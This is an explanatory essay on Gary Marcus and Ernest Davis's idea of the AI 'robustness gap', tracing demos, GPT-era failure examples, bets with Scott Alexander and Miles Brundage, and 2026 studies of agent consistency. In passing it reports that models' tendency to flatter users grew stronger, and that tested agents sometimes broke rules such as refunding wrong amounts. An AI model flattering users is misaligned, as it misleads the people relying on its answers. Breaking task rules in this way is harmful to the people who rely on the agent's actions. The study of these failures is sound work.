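# The robustness gap: Marcus and Davis on why AI demos overstate reliability

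## What Marcus and Davis mean by the robustness gap

The robustness gap is the difference between an AI system that works some of the time and one that works nearly always, including in unfamiliar conditions. The name comes from *Rebooting AI* (2019), a book for general readers by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who have worked together since 2012. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Uber bought his machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, in 2016. When the book came out, he was running another company, Robust.AI, which aimed to build more dependable robots, so he had both a commercial and a scientific stake in the subject. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university who specializes in commonsense reasoning, the everyday knowledge that stops a waiter from handing a guest a broken glass.

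Marcus and Davis claim that people who see an AI system succeed in a demonstration or in typical cases assume it is nearly reliable, even though it may fail without warning as soon as conditions change.

### Deep learning, scaling and unfamiliar cases

The book mainly criticizes deep learning, the dominant method in AI since about 2012. A deep-learning system is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Engineers show the network a large set of examples, such as labeled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The network learns to recognize a cat this way, without anyone writing rules for what a cat looks like. Large language models, the basis of today's chatbots, are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scaling means improving such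 systems with more data, more computation and larger networks. Marcus and Davis don't share its proponents' expectation that it will remove most failures.

In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis say that to work well, deep learning needs an immense amount of training data, and new cases must be fundamentally similar to that data. A difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Some of the shifts that cause trouble look trivial to a person. A self-driving car trained in one city may drive poorly in another, and a program trained to read black letters on white may do badly on white letters on black.

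Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrates the problem with an experiment he first ran in 1998. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. It copied new even numbers such as 1110 correctly, but when given 1111 it returned 1110, because the last digit had been 0 in every training example. A person who sees a few of these examples infers the rule "copy the number". The network had learned a different rule, which gives the right answer for every even number but the wrong one for every odd number. The network was tiny by later standards (Communications of the ACM quotes Marcus on its single hidden layer), so the experiment shows how this failure can happen but not how often it happens in large systems.

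An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that the training data covers poorly or not at all. Marcus writes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* that more complicated domains tend to have more of them. In an interview quoted by Wolff (2020) in *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described one from the early days of Google's driverless car, a little girl riding her bicycle the wrong way round a traffic circle. The engineers had no rule for that, so they had to write one, and they were adding rules every day. Edge cases overlap with distribution shift. Snow is an edge case for a car that learned to drive in Phoenix, but it becomes a distribution shift if the car is moved to Boston for the winter.

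### Three reasons people overrate AI

In the book's first chapter, "Mind the Gap", Marcus and Davis describe an "enormous gap" between ambition and reality, which they call the AI Chasm (quoted in Wolff). They divide it into three parts, which Marcus explained with examples in a podcast interview about the book (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 25*).

The gullibility gap is the tendency to read intelligence into small signs of it. Marcus's example is ELIZA, an early chatbot that played a psychiatrist by matching keywords. A user who mentioned trouble with a girlfriend might be asked to talk about family. Some users found this perceptive, although the program did not understand what a girlfriend or a family was.

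The illusory progress gap is the tendency to mistake solving part of a problem for solving all of it. For example, the owner of a voice assistant that turns off the lights on request concludes that machines can now understand speech, when the assistant has handled only a small fragment of language.

The robustness gap concerns how often a system succeeds at a job it can already do. Marcus told Rutt that many systems work 60 or 70 percent of the time and come nowhere near 100. People mistakenly assume that closing the gap only takes finishing touches. In its review of the book, getAbstract notes that one or two successes are enough to convince people that a system will succeed every time. This error is different from illusory progress. The voice assistant would give an illusion of progress even if it turned off the lights every time, whereas it would have a robustness gap if it failed whenever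 its owner had a cold.

Marcus's percentages combine two properties, robustness and consistency, which are worth distinguishing. Robustness, in the strict sense, means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change. Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is repeated. Reliability covers both. A system that is right 70 percent of the time might always fail on the same 30 percent of inputs, or it might fail at random on any input. Users can learn to avoid a fixed set of bad inputs if they can identify them. When failures are random, users need to try again and have some way of checking which answer is right.

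### Why success in some cases does not carry over

Marcus and Davis argue that a good score on familiar cases is evidence only about familiar cases, because a deep-learning system succeeds when new cases resemble its training data. Current AI works, they write, "provided that what it encounters isn't too different from what it has experienced before". Yet when a system does well on the cases its builders try, onlookers, and often the builders too, infer that a bit more work or data will enable it to handle the rest. That inference would hold if the remaining cases were similar. The board game Go meets this condition, since its rules have not changed in 2,500 years, but streets, hospitals and conversations keep producing situations that nobody recorded, so each new batch of data still leaves some out.

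Marcus made much the same point in *Deep Learning* (2018), a year before the book. He borrowed a Google team's comparison of machine learning to a high-interest credit card. Engineers can quickly build something that works in a limited set of circumstances, but the difficulty comes later, when they have to guarantee that it will work on data unlike anything in training.

The gap is harder to manage because people often can't tell where a system will start to fail. Marcus calls systems "pointillistic" when they succeed in many cases but fail in others that look much the same to a person. For example, an image classifier may recognise school buses but miss one lying on its side on a snowy road. Other researchers report the same problem. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes performance "cliffs", where a system's results collapse with little warning, and notes that human operators find it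 extremely hard to predict which changes in task or environment will cause one.

The argument depends most on its claim about open-ended settings, which is partly a claim about how often new situations occur. New situations will always arise on a public road, but as the data grows they might become so rare that a system reaches an acceptable error rate without having seen everything. The argument doesn't rule this out, and only evidence from particular tasks can settle the question.

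### How much failure is too much

How reliable a system must be depends on how much harm its failures do. Marcus contrasts a book recommender with a driverless car. If the recommender is right 60 or 70 percent of the time, the unlucky reader wastes a little money. If the car works 90 percent of the time, one trip in ten ends in an accident, so someone who commutes in it five days a week crashes every week. The car is unusable even though it succeeds more often than the recommender. Marcus and Davis's book gives a household example, a robot cook that makes perfect crème brûlée nine times out of ten and might set fire to the house on the tenth.

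Marcus and Davis turn this into an engineering standard in their chapter on trust, part of which appears in The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*. Software that tags holiday photographs can be 90 percent reliable and do no harm, they write, but it had better be much more reliable when police use it to look for suspects in surveillance pictures. For anything safety-critical they want the habits of other branches of engineering:

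- Safety margins. If an elevator will never carry more than half a ton, engineers make sure it can carry five. If a pedestrian detector seems good enough at 99.9999 percent, its designers should aim for 99.99999, which cuts the errors from one in a million to one in ten million.
- Stress tests, like the crash tests and climate trials that car makers run and that AI developers, in 2019, seldom had an equivalent for.
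- Redundancy and fail-safes. A bicycle has two brakes, and the space shuttle carried five identical computers and could fly on any one of them. A fail-safe is the last-ditch measure that prevents complete disaster once things have already gone badly wrong.

Marcus and Davis complained that AI's builders could not yet offer guarantees of this sort. They asked the reader to imagine an engine maker who promises that an engine works 95 percent of the time without saying at what temperatures. An accuracy figure from a test set has the same defect, because it holds for conditions like those of the test. The O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger worked in warm weather and failed in a cold-weather launch. In the interview that The Economist printed with the excerpt, Marcus called the validation of machine learning seat-of-the-pants. He said developers try a system in a range of circumstances and,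 if it works there, hope it will work in others.

### An observation, a diagnosis and a forecast

Marcus and Davis usually present the robustness gap together with an explanation of it and a prediction about it. A reader can accept one of these and reject the others.

People well outside Marcus and Davis's camp also observe that the gap exists. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known proponents of deep learning, describes a "huge gap" between a prototype and a product in *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*. His main example is medical imaging. Several research groups, his own among them, had published systems that read X-rays as well as radiologists or better. If such a system is moved from the top research hospital that supplied its data to an older hospital, with older machines and less well-trained technicians, it will probably miss conditions it used to spot and report others that are not there.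 Any human radiologist could make the same move and keep working. Ng had seen the same problem when a factory changed its lighting, and when a speech recogniser built mostly on adult voices began to attract younger users.

Ng does not share the diagnosis, though, and never suggests that deep learning is the wrong foundation. He proposes technical and procedural remedies: adding altered copies of examples to the training data, monitoring a system after launch, setting alarms, specifying the conditions in which it is safe to use, and building better benchmarks.

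Marcus and Davis think the robustness gap arises because deep-learning systems pick up statistical patterns but lack models of the world. Such a model is an internal representation of which things exist, what they are like and how they affect one another, and it is updated as events unfold. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) single out time, space and causality as concepts that machines should have from the start. A young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out why its holes have sharp edges and where to hold it, but they wrote that no AI of the day could properly relate an object's shape to its function. Someone with a model of the world can reason about a situation they have never seen before, so lacking one would explain failures under unfamiliar conditions. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus calls this the most central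 claim of his position and proposes hybrid systems that combine deep learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

Missing world models may well make deep learning brittle, but AI systems built on other principles were brittle too. Marcus himself writes that robustness has eluded the field "since the very beginning", a period that includes decades of classical AI, whose programs often had explicit models of their small worlds. Russell's story about Google's car concerns rules that engineers wrote by hand.

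Marcus also predicts that scaling will not close the gap. He grants that larger data sets and better network designs have value but thinks they will not be enough. He quotes an opposing view from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, and by a large margin. Marcus replies that the successes Sutton cites come from closed-ended domains such as games, object classification and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended.

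Later evidence affects these claims differently. A new failure supports the observation but provides little evidence about its cause. If a larger model of the same kind stops failing, that weakens the forecast. The diagnosis might still be right, because a network could acquire a working model of the world from enough data without anyone building it in. Marcus and Davis would then have been right about what was missing but wrong about how to get it. If failures persist as models grow, that supports the forecast, but the cause could be something mundane, such as an old X-ray machine.

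### Six questions for a claim about AI

Marcus and Davis also offer readers a practical test in *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, a Quartz article adapted from their book. Their example is Microsoft's announcement in January 2018 that it had created an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person". Newsweek's headline was "Robots Can Now Read Better than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". The system was R-NET, and the evidence was its score on a reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). The six questions are listed below, each followed by what is known about R-NET.

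1. What did the system actually do, rhetoric aside? It marked the stretch of a passage that answered a question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and the answer to every one is a segment of the text.

2. How general is the result? Marcus and Davis offer a short story in which Chloe and Alexander go for a walk, Alexander points out a cat, and Chloe goes to pet it. R-NET was built for questions like who went for a walk. Whether Chloe saw the cat is something the reader must infer, and SQuAD did not test inference of that kind.

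3. Is there a demo where outsiders can try their own examples? A leaderboard score gives them no such chance. Marcus and Davis are themselves reasoning from R-NET's design when they write that it could not have answered the question about Chloe; they report no trial.

4. If the system is better than humans, which humans, and how much better? R-NET matched the reference answer exactly 82.650 percent of the time, against 82.304 for people, a lead of about a third of a point. On SQuAD's other measure, F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, machines passed the human score of 91.22 only in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The humans were crowdworkers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) gives their terms: a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, at $9 an hour, which comes to six cents a question. The human score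 rested on a single worker's answer to each question, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced SQuAD's second version, concedes that this probably underestimates human accuracy.

5. How far does success at this task take us toward genuine AI, and is it of use in the real world? Not far toward AI, in the authors' view, because inferring what a text leaves out is the heart of reading. R-NET does better on usefulness, since a tool that finds answers in long documents is worth having even if it understands nothing.

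6. How robust is the system, and would it work on other data without massive retraining? Microsoft itself later wrote that such algorithms perform less well on documents from specialised domains. Another SQuAD system, in an example that Marcus reprints, correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl. Researchers then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, and it changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

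The critics were right that the original SQuAD test was too easy. Its second version added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable from the passage but aren't, to test whether systems could tell the difference. Deep-learning researchers raised the best F1 score on it from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47, above the human level, by March 2019.

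## Hand-picked failures, and the reply that larger models fix them

Marcus and Davis usually take a system that people have praised for a demonstration, vary the question slightly and publish the failures. Anyone who can use the system can do this, and readers need no technical training to see that an answer is wrong.

### Thirty pieces of silver

Google Talk to Books was a search tool that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist working at Google, announced in early 2018. Quartz wrote that it would "answer any question by reading thousands of books". In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis explain that Google had turned each sentence in 100,000 books into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. The tool answered a question by returning the 20 sentences whose vectors were most similar to the question's vector.

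Marcus and Davis asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, then changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", and then "betrayed" to "sold out". In August 2019 they repeated all three questions and posted the results on the book's update page. The table shows how many of the 20 answers they found to be about Judas each time.

| Question | In the book | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver? | 6 | 3 |
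| Who betrayed his teacher for 30 coins? | 2 | 1 |
| Who sold out his teacher for 30 coins? | 0 | 0 |

Performance dropped when the wording changed, even though anyone who knows the answer to the first question knows the answer to all three. This is a failure of robustness in the strict sense. It is a weaker example of a system that works until conditions change, because Talk to Books also did badly on the original question. Nine of the 20 answers in the book's test concerned Micah the Ephraimite, an obscure figure from the Book of Judges. Three versions of one question also can't show how often the tool failed on the questions people normally asked.

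Marcus and Davis recorded improvements as well as failures on the update page, so it helps show whether failures last. In two cases, Google had fixed the original example but still failed on a similar one. In April 2018, Google Search answered "Who is currently on the Supreme Court?" with only John Roberts. By July 2019 it gave the full list. It could also name the justices of 1973, the year of Roe v. Wade, but for 1980 it highlighted John Jay, the first Chief Justice. Google Translate had mistranslated a sentence about an electrician when it was in quotation marks. Five months later it got that right, but it still made mistakes if the sentence was in parentheses or the electrician was changed to an engineer.

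### Water bottles and grape juice

In his January 2020 essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus applied the method to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so Marcus wrote openings that need a little everyday knowledge to finish. In one, a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, and the model has to fill in how much water is left. GPT-2 failed this and many similar prompts.

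OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than 100 times larger. Marcus and Davis tested it for *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them. In the best-known prompt, someone has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

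Davis's *Writings for a general audience* links to the full results for 157 examples. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these totals were essentially meaningless because of how they had chosen the problems. They had designed them to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled sensibly without recording them. Some of the remaining examples were near duplicates.

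A collection like this can prove that a failure exists. The grape juice story, for example, shows that GPT-3 did not always know which drinks are harmless. But such a collection cannot show how common these failures are, because the people who assembled it were looking for them. It also cannot show whether the next model will make the same mistake.

### The case for scaling

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length, went further in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020). He argued that a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. GPT-3 had learned to continue many kinds of text, including jokes and bad fiction, so a silly continuation might mean only that the prompt looked like the start of something silly. The grape juice story, with its ominous build-up, could pass for the opening of a murder mystery.

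There was some evidence for this. When the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, then wrote a prompt with examples of nonsense questions answered with "yo be real", and GPT-3 began to pick out the nonsense. It had already been able to recognize nonsense questions, but Lacker's prompt had not led it to do so.

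Branwen's argument is a good defense of what GPT-3 could do but not of its reliability, because most users don't know which prompt will bring out the right answer. A model that has the knowledge but answers well or badly depending on how the question is phrased still has a robustness gap.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued from the track record instead. In *My Bet* (2022), he described a cycle that begins when a company releases an impressive model. Somebody (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says those tasks require true intelligence. Some months or years later, a bigger model of the same kind does them easily, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander expected the cycle to continue.

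He tested this by giving a newer OpenAI model the exact prompts that Marcus had reported as failures. He added a similar problem of his own to each, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. The model could now add one trophy to two and count the cookies on four plates. Its answers still placed a set of keys left in a pub in the owner's purse, and left a third of a litre in the water bottle after all the water had come out. GPT-4, the next generation, solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

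Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods exploiting computation win in the end, which is a general reason to expect larger models to fix these failures. He says researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short run, but then progress levels off and a simpler method overtakes those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If the pattern holds, the explicit knowledge that Marcus and Davis want to add will help for a while and then hinder progress.

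Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best, though, and the best method may still fail too often for a safety-critical job. It is also not an endorsement of language models in particular. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast from Sutton that they will not represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 over this argument. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it could not follow complicated instructions. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it produced the right sort of shapes but arranged them wrongly. The task requires compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Alexander expected such problems to disappear within "a few months of future research", as he recalled in *Now I Really Won That AI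 Bet*. Vitor thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

The terms of the bet included five prompts. One was for a stained-glass image of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Another was for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. A model could make ten images for each prompt, and only one had to be accurate. Alexander would win if any model succeeded on three of the five prompts by June 1, 2025.

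Alexander claimed victory after three months in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead, and readers objected that even apart from that, several details were wrong. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked its own raters, who agreed with the readers. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024, Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that two much newer systems still fell short.

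About two and a half years into the bet, Google's Imagen 3 got four of the five right with only four images per prompt, missing the raven, according to *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander declared victory again in July 2025. This time Marcus conceded, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, that Alexander had a strong case under the bet's specific terms, but he denied that AI had mastered compositionality.

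Both were right. Systems of the same general kind had fixed failures that Vitor thought would need human-level AI, although this took years rather than the months Alexander had first expected. But the bet's terms were lenient about reliability. If a model has a 30 percent chance of getting each image right, and the attempts are independent, it will get at least one right in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance per image, it will still do so about two times in three. A system could therefore meet the bet's terms while getting most of its images wrong, which is close to what Marcus and Davis mean by a robustness gap.

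### What a fair test would need

In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agrees that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he sees no reason to think that the underlying problem has gone away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he also objects to Alexander's summary that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end, and says he never claimed anything that strong.

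Rerunning old prompts on a new model can mislead, because once a failure appears online with commentary giving the right answer, it can end up in the new model's training data. Marcus and Davis raised this problem in *How Not to Test GPT-3* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Kosinski had reported that a version of GPT-3 was about as good as a nine-year-old at working out what other people falsely believe. The classic tests of this ability involve a character who doesn't know that somebody has moved or swapped an object, and a vast literature describes them. Marcus and Davis argued that a model trained on that literature might reproduce the expected answer without being able to reason about beliefs.

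Alexander's extra problems were a sensible but limited precaution against this, because training on a published problem may also make close variants of it easy for a model to solve.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the successor to GPT-3, on human ratings of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result does not help the case for hybrid systems, since InstructGPT is still a neural network, but it does mean that when a newer model corrects an earlier failure, the cause may be different training rather than greater size.

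Each side has proposed a test it would accept. Alexander's bet fixed the prompts, the deadline and the pass mark in advance, so that nobody could switch to harder tasks afterwards. Marcus, who preferred fresh questions, offered Alexander a bet before GPT-4 came out that he and Davis, given unrestricted access, would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. The offer is preserved on the *GPT-4* page of an archive of Alexander's blog. Developers could train a model on fixed prompts, while a day of free searching would turn up failures in almost any system, even one that is right 99.9 percent of the time. A better test would draw new questions by a rule that neither side controls and count all the answers.

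A Stanford study from late 2026 partly supports that reply. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) describes it in a Russian-language report for TechInsider. Owen Queen and a colleague chose 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished from new models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models almost never invented references. But around 60 percent of the quirks were still noticeable two years after publication, and three had grown stronger, including the tendency to flatter the user. Because the study reused published prompts, it measures how long known examples survive, and the wider class of failure may last longer.

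### How the forecasts have fared

Marcus made his most famous forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Researchers had found that language models improve in a regular way as they grow, and many expected this to continue. Marcus replied that these scaling "laws" were only observations and might stop holding, and that they measured how well a model predicts text, not how well it understands text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wished for the confidence of "a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus quoted both in Fortune (2025), where he argued that industry insiders had begun to admit in November 2024 that adding data and computation was producing smaller improvements.

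The essay was wrong as a forecast that progress in AI would stall. Marcus has since described his claim more narrowly, saying that scaling training data alone would not fix hallucinations (made-up facts) or faulty reasoning. That claim is harder to judge because developers did not rely on scaling alone. They also trained models by reward to reason at length, and connected them to search engines and other software. Marcus can argue that this shows they needed more than scale, though his opponents can reply that developers did not need to abandon deep learning.

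His bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, has clearer terms. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Several tasks demand reliability as well as ability:

- answering questions about new novels "reliably"
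- writing legal briefs without inventing a single case
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, with success on 20 papers out of 20.

Three other tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. If AI fails all three, Marcus wins even if it does everything else perfectly, so a win for him would not necessarily mean a robustness gap remains.

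In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. He also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct, crediting AI with perhaps one, reading comprehension. Since then, the mathematical task has come to look much closer. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The task requires 20 papers from different fields, however, and the bet remains open.

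Forecasters in general have done worse than Marcus did on that occasion, and they have mostly underestimated AI, whereas he warns about overestimating it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found only weeks later that her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

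*2025 in AI predictions* found the reverse: most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated AI. But it drew on notable public statements, and it noted that people who make those tend to expect a lot. Todd's result is the better guide to what informed people believed. It counts against the expectation that capabilities would level off, but it has little bearing on the robustness gap, because a score on a mathematics test does not measure how dependably a model does ordinary work.

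Marcus still thinks language models are unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he writes that they remain poor at following instructions, and he supports his warnings with studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. That evidence is indirect, since a company can fail to profit from a reliable tool that costs too much or that its staff don't use. Most of the article is about money, and Marcus admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. On reliability, he now concedes that "there is an argument that things are improving", but he doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested.

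## Controlled tests of how consistently AI systems succeed

Even a test that counts every answer can miss a robustness gap if it reports only an average score.

Suppose two imaginary systems each succeed on 90 percent of attempts at the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. One is erratic and has a 90 percent chance of success each time it attempts any task. The other is patchy and always solves the same 90 percent of tasks but never solves the rest.

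Two measures distinguish occasional success from consistent success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A system's benchmark score on either measure is the average over all the tasks.

| Attempts (k) | Erratic system, pass@k | Erratic system, pass^k | Patchy system, both measures |
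|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 43% | 90% |

A single demo makes the erratic system look more reliable than it is. The demo will probably go well, but a customer who then runs the same job eight times will probably see at least one failure. If the patchy system succeeds at a job once, it will keep succeeding at it. Its demo misleads only if the presenter picks one of the 90 percent of jobs it can do and the audience assumes it can do the others too.

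Only the patchy system has failures that users can learn to avoid. For example, if it never reads handwriting correctly, a person can process the handwritten forms instead.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured where real systems fall between these extremes. The Princeton group released a first version in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, covering 24 months of releases. They ran each model as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

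They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group kept only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and asked the agents how confident they were. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

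- Consistency: not only the same outcome from run to run, but also similar steps and a similar cost.
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy an agent keeps under each of these changes.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that does. The group left this out of the overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters.

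The researchers scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Over many runs, the patchy system would score 1 and the erratic system 0.64. The real agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. *New Paper*, an earlier summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30 to 75 percent, but its formula was faulty and gave zero to any task with mixed results. An agent can also score high by failing regularly, as the least accurate one did, with an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a consistency score of 0.80.

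Rewording the instructions hurt the agents' performance more than breaking their tools. Most agents coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, although the group concedes that its tests cover only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice. With paraphrased instructions, the worst agent kept 76 percent of its original accuracy and the best kept 96 percent. Marcus and Davis found the same weakness when they reworded their question about Judas, but the group reworded every task and counted all the results.

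The agents' expressed confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had failed. The group measured how often an agent expressed more confidence in a success than in a failure, where guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate agent solved 80 percent of tasks but scored 0.54 on this measure, so its users would have had little idea which tasks to check.

Overall, reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. However, the comparison is weakened because the group deliberately chose measures that do not rise automatically with accuracy, and because the reliability scores had less room to rise. Even the worst agent scored 0.69 out of 1 for overall reliability, and the best scored 0.87.

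The results are mixed for those who expect scaling to close the gap. Robustness, safety and calibration (the match between an agent's average confidence and its success rate) generally improved with model size. Consistency often did not, and small models frequently matched or beat larger ones. The group suggests that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs differ more. Scaling therefore seems to help more with changed conditions, which Marcus and Davis stress most, than with repeated runs of the same task.

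A proponent of scaling can reply that enough accuracy would solve the problem, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic but think unsupervised high-stakes work would need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100 percent in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. Their data can't settle this because it comes from two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and from models that predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

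### Easy questions, again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on much simpler tasks, using 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

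The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and on all four members of a family of questions, they averaged 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each 97 percent likely to be right will all be right only 89 percent of the time. The same five models scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the ability to answer the questions.

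The researchers chose questions in a way that makes failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and relatable and that a failure would be shocking. Requiring an error favors questions that models answer inconsistently, which are the most likely to produce a gap between one try and several. The 86 percent figure therefore shows that such questions still exist for the best models, and that a score of 97 percent can hide them, but it does not estimate how often those models handle easy questions dependably.

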